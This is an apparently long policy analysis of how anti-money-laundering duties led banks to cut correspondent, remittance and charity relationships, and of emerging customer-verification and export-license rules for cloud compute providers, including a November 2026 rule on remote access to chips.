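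The dispute matters because the Treasury concluded from its finding that the government has "limited authority" over some of the drivers of de-risking, especially banks' business decisions. That would be true if remittance shops earned banks too little regardless of AML checks. But if the shops are unprofitable mainly because of those checks, the government could change the checks or how examiners judge them. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the strategy's own 12 recommendations imply that the government can do quite a lot. They include better training for examiners and possible changes to the rules for money services businesses.

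The Treasury has since moved towards its critics' position. FinCEN's proposed rule of April 2026 is meant to reduce the risk of financial institutions being "inappropriately pressured into closing customer accounts". FinCEN quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's criticism of supervisors' "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". Under the rule, a bank that had properly established an AML program could face an enforcement action or a significant supervisory action only for significant or systemic failures to carry it out. If examiners followed the rule, p would fall for a bank that made an isolated mistake about one customer. The rule was not yet final on September 10, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on preparing for it.

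On November 17, FinCEN proposed another rule, on customer due diligence. The FDIC (2026) welcomed it as part of an effort to cut unnecessary burdens and said it would give banks more freedom to concentrate on the greatest threats. The rule could lower C. The Treasury changed its position under a new administration with a general policy of deregulation, so the change is weak evidence about what caused the closures.

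### Evidence that would separate the two views

In GAO's 2019 report, banks that had closed money transmitters' accounts commonly said that the customer hadn't supplied the information they needed, or that compliance costs had made the account unprofitable. They also cited the extra regulatory attention these customers attracted. GAO used the same survey in *Banking at the Border, Money Laundering, and “Derisking”* (2018), which estimated that 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because of that attention. These answers support the critics, but bankers have a motive to blame the regulator for unpopular decisions, and a bank that gives several reasons hasn't shown which was decisive.

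Banks' actions would be better evidence than their statements. A researcher could compare customers who bring in the same revenue but need very different checks, such as a laundromat and a remittance shop that each earn the bank $3,000 a year. If the bank closes both accounts, the revenue was probably too low. If it closes only the shop's, the difference must come from C or from p × F. It would help to see how the bank responds if the shop offers to pay for its own checks, because a bank that still refused would probably be worried about punishment rather than staff costs.

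Researchers could also study what happens when supervision becomes stricter but the written rules and the customers stay the same. The Italian study did this for suspicious transaction reports, and the same method would work for account closures if the authorities collected data on them. If closures rose more at banks after an inspection than at banks that had none, the difference would be hard to explain by low revenue.

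If FinCEN's two proposals take effect at different times, they could also help show why banks drop remittance shops. If banks took the shops back after the limits on enforcement began but before the due diligence rule did, that would suggest they had mainly feared punishment. If they waited until the due diligence rule made checks cheaper, that would point to compliance costs. If they still refused the shops after both changes, the Treasury's original emphasis on business decisions would look more reasonable, although banks might also doubt that the new leniency would last.

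## Evidence that anti-money-laundering duties caused the withdrawals, and who lost access

The first premise is that banks dropped whole classes of lawful customers and that AML duties led them to do it. Correspondent banking is the best place to test both claims, because most payments between countries travel as messages over one network, SWIFT, and central banks have published counts of those messages going back to 2011. Nobody keeps a similar count for remittance shops or charities, so the evidence about them comes mostly from surveys and individual cases.

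### The fall in correspondent relationships

The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes the counts. It treats a correspondent as active if it sent or received at least one payment message during the year, and it counts each pair of countries separately. If banks in Jamaica exchange messages with three banks in the United States and two in Britain, Jamaica has five active correspondents. A large American bank that serves 60 countries is counted 60 times, so the figures measure links rather than the number of banks.

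*On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) found that the number of correspondent banking links fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018. The World Council of Credit Unions (WOCCU), using the committee's data, reported a fall of about 25 percent by 2020. Judging by regional losses over the next two years, the total fall had probably reached about 30 percent by 2022.

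CPMI (2023) breaks the decline down by region and currency. The figures below count the banks abroad that received payments from each region.

| Region | Fall in active correspondents, 2011–22 | Fall for US dollar payments |
|---|---|---|
| Melanesia | 63% | 76% |
| Caribbean | 52% | 51% |
| Eastern Africa | 38% | 44% |
| Northern Europe | 36% | 42% |
| Middle Africa | 21% | 34% |
| Northern America | 19% | 19% |

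These are the newest official figures. The committee promised annual updates only until 2023, and *Cross-border payments* (Smets, 2025), a speech by a senior BIS economist, still relied on the 2011–22 series. Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* (2026) reports that the decline slowed in 2024 and 2025, but this is hard to confirm now that the official series has ended.

The timing partly fits the explanation that enforcement caused the withdrawals. US regulators imposed their largest fines between 2012 and 2017. In Eastern Europe, the number of links fell by only 0.5 percent in 2012, but by 3 percent in 2014 and 5.9 percent in 2017, and the pattern in Africa was similar. But Latin America and the Caribbean lost 4.1 percent of their links in 2012, mostly before the first of those fines.

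The evidence by currency is also mixed. US authorities have more power over payments in dollars than in other currencies, and dollar links fell faster than total links in most regions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators, had already found this pattern in data up to 2017. However, euro links fell faster than dollar links in Eastern Africa (55 percent for euros, 44 percent for dollars) and the Caribbean (59 percent for euros, 51 percent for dollars). American enforcement can't be the whole explanation unless it also deterred banks from handling payments in other currencies.

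### Which countries lost most

If AML duties caused the withdrawals, countries with weak controls on money laundering should have lost more correspondent banks than others. Rice and von Peter tested this by comparing each country's losses between 2012 and 2018 with its economic growth, trade, perceived corruption and record with FATF, among other things.

The average country in the sample lost 24 percent of its active correspondents. Countries that FATF repeatedly designated as high-risk lost a further 20 to 25 percentage points. A short spell on FATF's list of monitored countries had a weak effect, if any. A country that scored 20 points worse on an index of perceived corruption lost about 4 percent more of its correspondents. Countries with strong economic growth and growing trade kept more of theirs.

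Unexpectedly, the number of years a country had spent on the US sanctions list made no clear difference, and some countries under long-standing sanctions, such as South Sudan, gained correspondents. This may be because the worst cases, including Syria and North Korea, were also on FATF's high-risk list, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

The comparison is good evidence that banks took a country's AML record into account. It is much less useful for explaining the overall fall, because it can only account for differences between countries. Stricter enforcement affected banks everywhere, so its general effect would be mixed with every other worldwide cause in the 24 percent that the average country lost. A country that spends years on FATF's list is also likely to have weak courts and unreliable company records, which could deter a bank even if it had no duty to check. Rice and von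 Peter call their analysis preliminary.

Northern Europe lost 36 percent of its links and Middle Africa only 21 percent, although few banks would consider Northern Europe the riskier region. One possible reason is that Northern Europe had far more links to spare. Even after the decline it had more than 18,000, compared with about 700 in Middle Africa. A bank in Stockholm that loses one of several German correspondents may hardly notice, so the same percentage fall can do very different amounts of harm.

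### Countries on FATF's grey list

FATF updates its lists of countries with weak safeguards three times a year. The milder list, which banks usually call the grey list, doesn't ban payments. Because the announcements come on fixed dates, researchers can compare payments before and after a country is added to the list.

In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), written for the Center for Global Development, Collin, Cook and Soramäki used monthly counts of customers' payments between countries from January 2004 to August 2014 to compare listed countries with others, allowing for each country's own trend. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to ignore inconvenient results.

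After a country joined the list, the number of payments it received from the rest of the world fell by 7 to 10 percent. Payments sent from the country showed no consistent change, although a fall was expected there too because banks also worry about laundered money coming in. There was only limited evidence of an effect on trade.

Collin and colleagues found no sign that banks in strictly supervised countries cut their payments to listed countries the most. If anything, listed countries were more likely to lose payments from countries whose own AML institutions were weak. This is another result that fits the AML explanation poorly, because banks under strict supervision have the most to fear from a regulator and so should have cut the most.

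These results don't rule out a large effect on correspondent relationships. A bank that loses its correspondent in New York can send the same payment through London, so the number of payments may not change when a relationship ends. The data also leave out the value and final destination of each payment. They stop two months after the largest fine of the period, just as links began to disappear faster in several regions.

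Later work did find effects on trade and costs. *No Country for Dirty Money* (Lee, Fracassi and Roukny) used the timing of FATF's country evaluations and found that stronger AML policies reduced trade between pairs of countries by 4 percent. Most of the decline was in types of trade that launderers often use to move money, so some of it may have been intended. Foreign direct investment rose by 8 percent, so stricter rules also seem to have reassured some investors. *Clean Money, High Costs* (Stebunovs, 2025) found that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. We would expect this if AML duties caused the withdrawals, but it seems to conflict with the pattern in the grey-list study.

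### The BNP Paribas fine and exporters in emerging Europe

Suppose a Croatian furniture maker sells tables to a shop in Chicago. The two companies' banks probably have no accounts with each other, so the payment has to pass through a correspondent bank. The correspondent may also help with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the exporter shows it has shipped the goods. If the furniture maker's bank loses its correspondents, the sale may fall through even though both companies still want it.

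*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens, starting from a change in American enforcement. Rules against financial crime had existed for decades, but authorities often enforced them weakly. In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas was fined $8.9 billion for breaking US sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. It had set aside $1.1 billion for legal costs, and the previous record fine was the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in December 2012 over money laundering. The US Department of Justice also made clear that it could bring a case in an American court over any transaction, anywhere, that threatened the integrity of the US financial system.

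This came close to the test proposed earlier, in which supervision becomes stricter while the written rules stay the same. Borchert and colleagues point out that concentration in correspondent banking was stable in the two years before 2014 and rose afterwards.

The study covered Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. The researchers surveyed 23 local banks to find out how many correspondents each had at different times, then located the banks' branches and matched them with the accounts of nearby companies. They compared similar exporters in the same country and industry, some in towns where at least one branch had lost a correspondent relationship and others in towns where no branch had yet lost one. The matched sample had 23,751 companies in 706 towns and cities.

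A later version of the study mainly compared companies by the bank each one used instead of by town. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by two of the researchers, gives the newer estimates.

| Effect of losing a correspondent | By town (2023) | By the company's main bank (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exporting, at first | 3.8 points lower | 5.2 points lower |
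| Chance of exporting, after four years | 35.2 points lower | 19.8 points lower |
| Export revenue | 53% lower after two years | 57% lower after four years |

The estimates for the chance of exporting after four years differ widely. The lower one is safer to use, and even that is a very large effect.

Some companies made up for part of the loss by selling more at home, though this took a few years and total revenue still fell. In the 2023 version, affected companies had 3.3 percent fewer employees than similar companies within a year and 11.8 percent fewer after four years. *Broken Relationships* (Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues), the version due to appear in the *Review of Financial Studies*, also reports that some companies closed.

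Small and young companies lost most because they found it especially hard to move to another bank. Switching was difficult for anyone in the affected towns, where on average about 60 percent of branches had lost a correspondent relationship. A bank that still had good foreign connections could choose among the exporters looking to switch, and would probably prefer a large company with a long record. Companies also suffered more if their bank had few correspondents to begin with, since losing even one could leave the bank without enough payment and trade services. An earlier version of the paper, *The fight against financial crime* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2021), similarly found that industries with many small local firms lost more trade than those with large multinationals.

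The researchers also looked at trade in 17 emerging European countries in the year after the BNP Paribas fine. Export growth was 8 percentage points lower in countries that had lost many correspondents than in countries that had lost few or none, and import growth was 24 points lower. This comparison is less reliable than the one between companies, because countries differ in many other ways.

All these estimates measure what happened after a correspondent left. They don't show why it left, because an exporter suffers equally whether the correspondent feared a fine or wanted to save money. The evidence for blaming enforcement is the timing of the withdrawals and another survey, by Borchert and colleagues, which 91 local banks in 28 countries completed in 2019. Asked for the main reasons for the decline in correspondent relationships, 37 percent of the banks said there was too little business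 to justify the extra customer checks, and 32 percent directly blamed stricter AML enforcement. Only 3 percent considered lower demand from their own customers important. Local banks may prefer to blame foreign regulators rather than their own poor controls, but they should know whether their customers still want to send money abroad.

The first premise is also weakened because BNP Paribas paid for breaking sanctions, which are outright prohibitions, and not for failing to check its customers properly. Banks use much of the same staff and software for both duties, and the researchers treat them together as financial-crime enforcement. Their study is strong evidence of what such enforcement can do to lawful businesses, but it doesn't show how much of the damage KYC duties would have done without sanctions.

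### Who lost service

In surveys from the period, banks gave the cost of compliance as one reason for ending or reducing relationships. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about three-quarters of 20 large international banks said they had reduced their correspondent relationships. Collin and colleagues report that over 60 percent of the large banks in this survey named the cost of customer checks as a cause. They also cite a 2014 International Chamber of Commerce survey of 298 banks, in which more than 31 percent said they had ended relationships because of rising compliance costs.

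One British bank's figures help explain these answers. A correspondent account normally cost it no more than £2,400 a year to maintain, but enhanced checks could add between £7,000 and £20,000. A small foreign bank would then have to bring in several times the normal revenue to remain worth serving.

**Money transfer firms.** Of the 82 money transfer operators that replied to a separate World Bank survey of the remittance market in 2015, 28 percent said they no longer had access to a bank account. The figure for their agents was 45 percent. The sample was small, and operators that had lost their accounts had the most reason to reply, so the true shares may have been lower.

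The best-known case is Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia. In May 2013, five months after HSBC's record fine, Barclays announced that it would close the accounts of Dahabshiil and most of the other money transfer firms it served in Britain. Barclays said some firms in the industry lacked proper checks against crime, but it didn't accuse Dahabshiil of laundering money. Dahabshiil sued, and in November the High Court in London ordered Barclays to keep the account open until a trial. The two sides settled in April 2014, and Barclays gave the company several more months to make other arrangements.

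Barclays' decision fits the definition of de-risking unusually well, because the bank judged the industry as a whole and applied that judgment to companies with very different records. The possible harm was also far greater than anything Barclays stood to lose. Remittances to Somalia equaled more than a quarter of the country's economy, according to Rice and von Peter.

**Businesses on the US–Mexico border.** GAO's 2018 study estimated that 80 percent of banks near the border had closed accounts over money-laundering risk, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. Not all of these banks were necessarily de-risking, since some of the customers may really have been laundering money.

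GAO also examined where banks closed branches. Counties with a higher money-laundering risk were more likely to lose them, and this risk seemed to matter more along the border than elsewhere. But urban counties and those with younger or richer residents were also more likely to lose branches. Young people with smartphones need branches less, so part of the decline would have happened whatever the AML rules were.

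**Charities.** In 2017, the Charity & Security Network, an American association of nonprofits, published a survey of organizations working abroad. About two-thirds reported trouble with banks. The most common problem was delayed transfers, which affected 37 percent. Far fewer had lost an account. A transfer that arrives two months late can ruin a relief project, but counting every delay as de-risking would exaggerate how many charities banks had dropped.

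**Small businesses.** In 2014 Standard Chartered told thousands of small business customers in the United Arab Emirates that it would close their accounts within a month, according to the South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking*. The newspaper linked such closures to recent fines. The bank is very unlikely to have examined thousands of businesses separately and found them all too risky.

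**Banks in sanctioned countries.** The most recent evidence concerns banks disadvantaged mainly by their location. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) studies the rapid growth of sanctions between 2021 and 2025. In countries where sanctions expanded sharply, banks that were not themselves sanctioned also lost connections to Western payment networks. An earlier summary of the paper names Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia as examples. Matvos and Neiman consider de-risking the likely explanation. A correspondent could legally continue to serve these banks but would have to make sure that none of their payments came from a sanctioned bank in the same country.

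### Where the customers and their money went

Most banks that lost a correspondent found another way to make payments, though usually a longer one. Rice and von Peter used data on banks' deposits with each other to work out which countries could still pay one another in 2018. Of nearly 46,000 possible routes from one country to another, at least 14 percent were direct. Another 74 percent went through one other country, and 6 percent went through two. Only eight destinations couldn't receive money through this network, and four of them, all Pacific islands, couldn't send any either.

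Longer payment routes usually cost more and take more time because, as Smets points out, every bank along the way has to repeat the AML and sanctions checks. In the survey by Borchert and colleagues, banks that still had access to correspondent services said the cost had risen by an average of 35 percent between 2017 and 2019. New correspondents in other countries replaced some of those that left, and the share of correspondents that were American or German fell from 73 percent in 2013 to 60 percent in 2019.

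The fees migrants paid to send money home fell in most countries between 2012 and 2018, even where correspondent banks were leaving. However, Rice and von Peter found that every country where fees rose had lost correspondents, and that fees generally fell less where more correspondents had left. Competition from money transfer firms and mobile phone services may have hidden some of the effect of these losses on fees.

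Regulators also worried that customers would turn to channels that nobody monitors. When CPMI announced the 20 percent decline in 2019, its chair, Benoît Cœuré, warned that the decline might push people towards "shadow" payment services such as cryptocurrencies. This would defeat part of the purpose of AML duties, because a bank that drops a customer can no longer report that customer's activity.

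The evidence that payments moved into informal networks or cash is suggestive at best. Most countries that lost correspondents received more remittances in 2018 than in 2012, so money was still arriving. Some of it may have come through informal networks, but much could have come through other banks or licensed transfer firms. Rice and von Peter also found that the United States ships more $100 bills to countries with more perceived corruption. But people in such countries have other reasons to want dollars in cash, including unstable currencies and distrust of local banks.

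Charities provide the most direct evidence. In the 2017 survey, 42 percent said they sometimes carried cash when they couldn't send money through a bank. Cash carried by an aid worker is much easier to steal than money in a bank account, and the authorities have no record of who receives it.

Collin and colleagues report that Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, blamed de-risking for a fall in recorded remittances to Somalia and five Asian countries in 2014 and 2015. But AUSTRAC's figures don't show whether migrants stopped sending money or began sending it by courier.

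Criminals seem to have adapted as well. RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home* reports that cash-intensive businesses expanded at home after a crackdown on offshore financial centers, which suggests that some of the illicit activity had moved there. We can learn little about honest customers from this, but it suggests that closing one route can make dirty money harder to see without stopping it.

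### Other reasons banks withdrew

Bank mergers can reduce the number of correspondents without anyone refusing a customer. If two local banks each use Citibank and then merge, one of the two relationships disappears. Mergers explain much of the decline in a few countries. In Azerbaijan, the number of foreign correspondents fell by 33 percent between 2011 and 2022, but the number of local banks fell by 39 percent, so the remaining banks had more correspondents each, on average. In Belize, by contrast, correspondents fell by 54 percent and local banks by only 11 percent, according to CPMI.

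Mergers seem to explain little of the worldwide decline. Rice and von Peter note that most large international banks that merged did so before 2012. Local banking became more concentrated in 70 countries, but this accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in losses between countries, and the effect disappeared once their analysis included other factors. Banks also weren't opening enough foreign branches to replace their correspondents.

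Cost-cutting after the 2008 financial crisis is a more plausible cause of the withdrawals. Banks were earning less and were less willing to take risks, and many reconsidered which foreign markets were worth staying in. Deutsche Bank cited complexity, costs and risk when it announced in 2015 that it would close most of its operations in Russia. In a 2017 FSB survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40 percent of banks named a change in business strategy as a reason for ending relationships. About a third said relationships were no longer profitable because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and 22 percent mentioned compliance or reputation.

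A country's record on money laundering seems to have affected how many correspondent banks it lost more than the size of its economy did. If banks had only been cutting unprofitable markets, we would expect the smallest economies to have lost the most, but the CPMI figures don't fit this very well. Countries with economies below $10 billion lost about 20 percent of their correspondents, and those with economies between $100 billion and $1 trillion lost about 22 percent. Only the 15 largest economies did noticeably better, losing 12 percent.

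The growth in payments is harder to interpret. The number and total value of cross-border payments kept rising while correspondents disappeared, so a fall in worldwide demand doesn't explain the withdrawals. Correspondent banking may have been becoming more efficient, with fewer banks each handling more payments. The Bahamas, for example, lost 48 percent of its correspondents while its payments rose by 55 percent. But world totals can hide declines in individual countries, such as Belize, where payments fell by 27 percent. AML duties themselves also favor large correspondents, which can spread the fixed cost of checks over more payments.

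FATF's 2015 list of the drivers of de-risking also included factors other than AML. FATF writes the AML standards, so it had an obvious interest in spreading the blame. Banks did have several motives, but other items on the list overlap with AML duties, just as profitability does. For example, a bank's reputation is at risk partly because regulators publish the fines they impose.

### How much AML duties explain

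Answers to the FSB survey suggest that financial-crime rules were behind roughly a fifth to slightly more than half of the withdrawals from correspondent banking. The low estimate counts only banks that mentioned compliance or reputation. The high estimate adds every bank that complained about unprofitable relationships, assuming they all meant the cost of checks. Both estimates are based on shares of banks rather than of lost relationships, and banks could have had several reasons at once, so the true figure may lie outside this range. AML duties probably don't explain nearly all of the decline, since Northern Europe lost over a third of its links, but they probably explain more than a negligible share, since countries on FATF's high-risk list did much worse than others.

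The share of withdrawals caused by AML duties was probably higher for money transfer firms. These firms had served migrants for years, demand for remittances was growing, and the banks that dropped them usually cited the risk of crime or the cost of checks. Without AML duties, some banks would still have found small transfer firms too unprofitable to keep, but it is hard to see why Barclays would have dropped most of the industry at once.

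AML duties and sanctions probably caused most of the delays charities faced, since a bank has little other reason to hold up a transfer to a war zone for weeks. They explain a smaller share of the branch closures on the Mexican border, where customers' habits were also changing.

The first premise therefore holds in the sense that AML duties, together with sanctions, led banks to drop some classes of lawful customers they would otherwise have kept. These pressures don't explain the whole retreat from correspondent banking. None of the evidence separates the effect of the duty to identify customers from the effects of the fines and prohibitions that came with it, and a country that adopted only the identification duty might see far fewer closures.

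## What compute providers must find out about their customers

Banks face several duties at once, but the rules for compute providers are easier to separate. A government can require a provider to identify its customers, report certain uses of its machines, or get a license before serving certain customers. Most of the debate has been about identification, but the main American rule now in force is a license requirement.

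| | Identify customers | Report uses | Refuse customers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme (2023) | Above a computing threshold | Customers who match a high-risk profile | Those the government names | Researchers' proposal |
| Commerce's IaaS proposal (2024) | Every foreign customer | Large AI training runs by foreign customers | Only after a special order | Not adopted |
| Section 744.24 of the export rules (2026) | Not ordered, but often necessary | No general duty | Companies with parents in China and other listed countries, above a threshold, unless licensed | In force since November 19, 2026 |
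| Remote Access Security Act | No | No | Would let Commerce require licenses | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| India's cybersecurity directions (2022) | Every customer | Security incidents | No | In force |

### The 2023 proposal for checks above a threshold

Egan and Heim would set their threshold for full checks in total operations, the number of calculations the chips perform for a customer. A provider can estimate this from the chip-hours on its invoices. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 Nvidia H100s, chips that AI developers widely used for training in 2023, for 30 days. Each H100 can perform up to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chips run at 40 percent of that speed, they perform about 10^24 operations in total.

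The government would revise the threshold regularly in consultation with industry, partly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Customers could stay below the threshold by dividing a job among several providers, much as bank customers split up transactions to avoid a report. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. They asked for official guidance on how competitors could share information for this purpose without breaking antitrust law.

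For customers above the threshold, the provider would gather information, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile written by the government. Banks, by contrast, have to decide for themselves what counts as suspicious, and an examiner may later disagree. A provider with a clear profile would have less to fear from an honest mistake, and so less reason to refuse customers who didn't match it. Customers who did match might still lose access before anyone had investigated them.

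Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They argued that it would take business from American cloud companies and encourage China to build its own capacity. They suggested restricting access to large amounts of computing only for companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods. Checking a name against a list is much cheaper than finding out who owns each customer, although a listed company can try to avoid detection by using a new subsidiary.

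Egan and Heim also wanted the scheme to stop an AI system acting on its own from renting more computing power for itself, a purpose bank checks don't have. Providers would therefore confirm that each customer was a legitimate legal entity.

### The 2024 proposal to identify every foreign customer

Commerce's January 2024 proposal combined President Trump's 2021 order on identity checks with President Biden's October 2023 order, which added duties concerning resellers and the training of large AI models.

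A provider would have had to verify every foreign customer. It would also have had to identify the beneficial owners of companies, using nearly the same 25 percent ownership test as American banks. A startup registered in Delaware could therefore have needed the full check if a foreign investor owned a quarter of it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had asked for comments on the idea in 2021 and received 21. Several commenters wanted a risk-based approach, and the bureau responded with standards that took account of each provider's size, complexity and risk. Others doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to get around identity verification. If they were right, the checks would mostly burden honest customers.

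At Commerce's estimate of $39 a check, a provider that opened 5,000 foreign accounts in a year would spend $195,000 on checks. That is a trivial sum for a company such as Amazon. For a small web host whose foreign customers each pay $5 a month, the same sum would be 65 percent of what those customers pay in their first year.

Resellers would have been harder to deal with. The bureau proposed that American providers make sure their foreign resellers verified their own foreign customers. A provider would also have had to stop a reseller from offering the provider's services if the reseller didn't report foreign customers who used those services to train large AI models. The provider would have depended on the reseller's checks, as a bank depends on a remittance shop's, and might have decided that a reseller that brought in little business wasn't worth the effort.

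The reporting duty would have covered far fewer customers. A provider would have had to tell Commerce when it knew that a transaction could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce would have decided which technical features put a model in this category and updated them as the technology changed. Biden's order set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations, about 100 times as many as the 30-day job in the earlier example.

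A provider could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks by sending Commerce a written description of its program for preventing abuse. Commerce would then have decided whether the program followed good security practice. An exemption could also have covered one type of account or one reseller. Some commenters objected that any exemption would defeat the purpose of the order. Writing and running such a program also costs roughly the same for a small provider as for a much larger one, so the exemption would probably have helped big companies most.

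The proposal would also have let Commerce, after an investigation, order providers to block or restrict accounts held by a particular foreign person, or by people in a country that many hackers used as a base. An order against a country could have excluded all its residents, most of them innocent. Commenters warned that foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States to avoid the risk of such an order.

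None of this is binding. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the presidential mandate for reports on AI training and for the duties concerning resellers. His own 2021 order on identity checks stayed in place, but it had not led to a binding duty by spring 2026.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had meanwhile tried another approach. Its *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025, warned IaaS providers that they could be aiding an export violation if they helped certain foreign customers train an advanced model, and advised them to ask whether the customer meant to export the finished model. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it, along with its exceptions for small orders, in November 2026.

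### The export rule of November 2026

For years, American export controls applied to chips but not to renting them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud wasn't subject to its export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a data center in another country, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

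The new rule changes this by controlling the chips according to how data centers use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce issued the 132-page rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without first asking for public comment. The rule already applies, though the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

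The license requirement is in a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A company needs a license if all of the following are true:

1. It exports advanced AI chips or servers, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
2. It knows that a data center will use them to provide computing power to companies based in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.
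3. The amount of computing power is above 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure that American export controls use for chips.

Country Group D:5 is the list of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. A customer's ultimate parent is the company at the top of its ownership chain. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese for this purpose, but a Singapore company doesn't count as Chinese just because its founder is a Chinese citizen.

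The rule applies to compute providers as well as chip sellers. Under its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a data center that starts supplying such customers after receiving its chips also needs a license. The duty can fall on the owner, the operator or anyone else who makes the transfer. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), adds that the duty can fall even on a company that had no part in the original sale. An American chip in a foreign-made server is still covered, however small its share of the server's value.

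The bureau will decide license applications case by case. That is less strict than normally refusing them, but it gives a provider little idea of its chances of approval. A customer who needs chips next week is also unlikely to wait for a decision.

Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shopper or posts for a social media user, are exempt. The bureau considers them a smaller threat to national security. To rely on this exception, a provider has to know both who owns the customer and what the customer is using the chips for. The provider can't tell from chip-hours alone whether a Chinese retailer is recommending products or training a general-purpose model.

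Data centers that already supplied such customers above the threshold before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also points out that the bureau made significant but contestable claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements that gave Chinese companies remote access. A provider that relied on the bureau's old advice may now have to worry about its past customers too.

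The rule has a separate requirement for selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau believes that buyers there are unusually likely to divert them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explains that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can, even if both would rent the chips to the same customers.

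### How many chips the threshold allows

TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | About 5,000 | About 2,400 |
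| H100 (2022) | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 (2024) | About 36,000 | About 330 |

The number of chips the limit allows falls as chips improve. A limit that allows 95 servers with eight H100s each allows only about 42 with eight B200s each. The limit will apply to smaller and smaller installations if the bureau never raises it.

Even so, 760 H100s are far more than most small startups use. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, they would cost about $1.4 million a month to rent. But the threshold is low compared with the 10^26 operations in Biden's order. If 760 H100s ran continuously at 40 percent of their top speed, they would need more than ten years to perform that many. Biden's order also counted only the operations used to train one model, while section 744.24 counts the capacity that a data center makes available to a customer, even if the customer only runs finished models.

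Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading customers over several buildings. Suppose a company has three linked sites and rents 300 H100s at each to Chinese-owned customers. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, but together they provide 14.2 million, so the company needs a license.

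It is less clear whether the capacity rented to different customers also has to be added together. The bureau's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If the limit applies to each customer separately, a provider could serve any number of small Chinese-owned companies without a license. If it applies to all of them together, the provider has to keep a running total, because one more small customer could take it over the limit. Morrison Foerster seems to favor the second reading, since it advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to these customers from the rest. It also lists how capacity should be added up as a key subject for public comments. Until the bureau settles the question, a cautious provider will probably add up the capacity it rents to all of these customers.

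### Why an export rule requires customer checks

Section 744.24 doesn't require providers to verify every customer's identity, and a provider could in theory comply without asking for a passport. In practice, any provider with enough chips to pass the threshold needs to know who is behind at least some of its accounts.

A provider also can't protect itself by not asking. The license requirement depends on "knowledge", and the export regulations define this to include awareness that something is highly probable. The bureau can infer this awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". If a new company with a Shenzhen billing address orders 1,000 H100s and the provider decides not to ask who owns it, the provider would struggle to claim that it didn't know. A provider that asked, checked the answer and was deceived by convincing documents would be in a much better position.

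The bureau says that data centers must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This duty is broader than the license requirement. If a Chinese fund owns 10 percent of a French startup, the startup's ultimate parent isn't Chinese, so serving the startup doesn't by itself require a license. The provider is still supposed to find out about the fund and make sure it doesn't control the startup.

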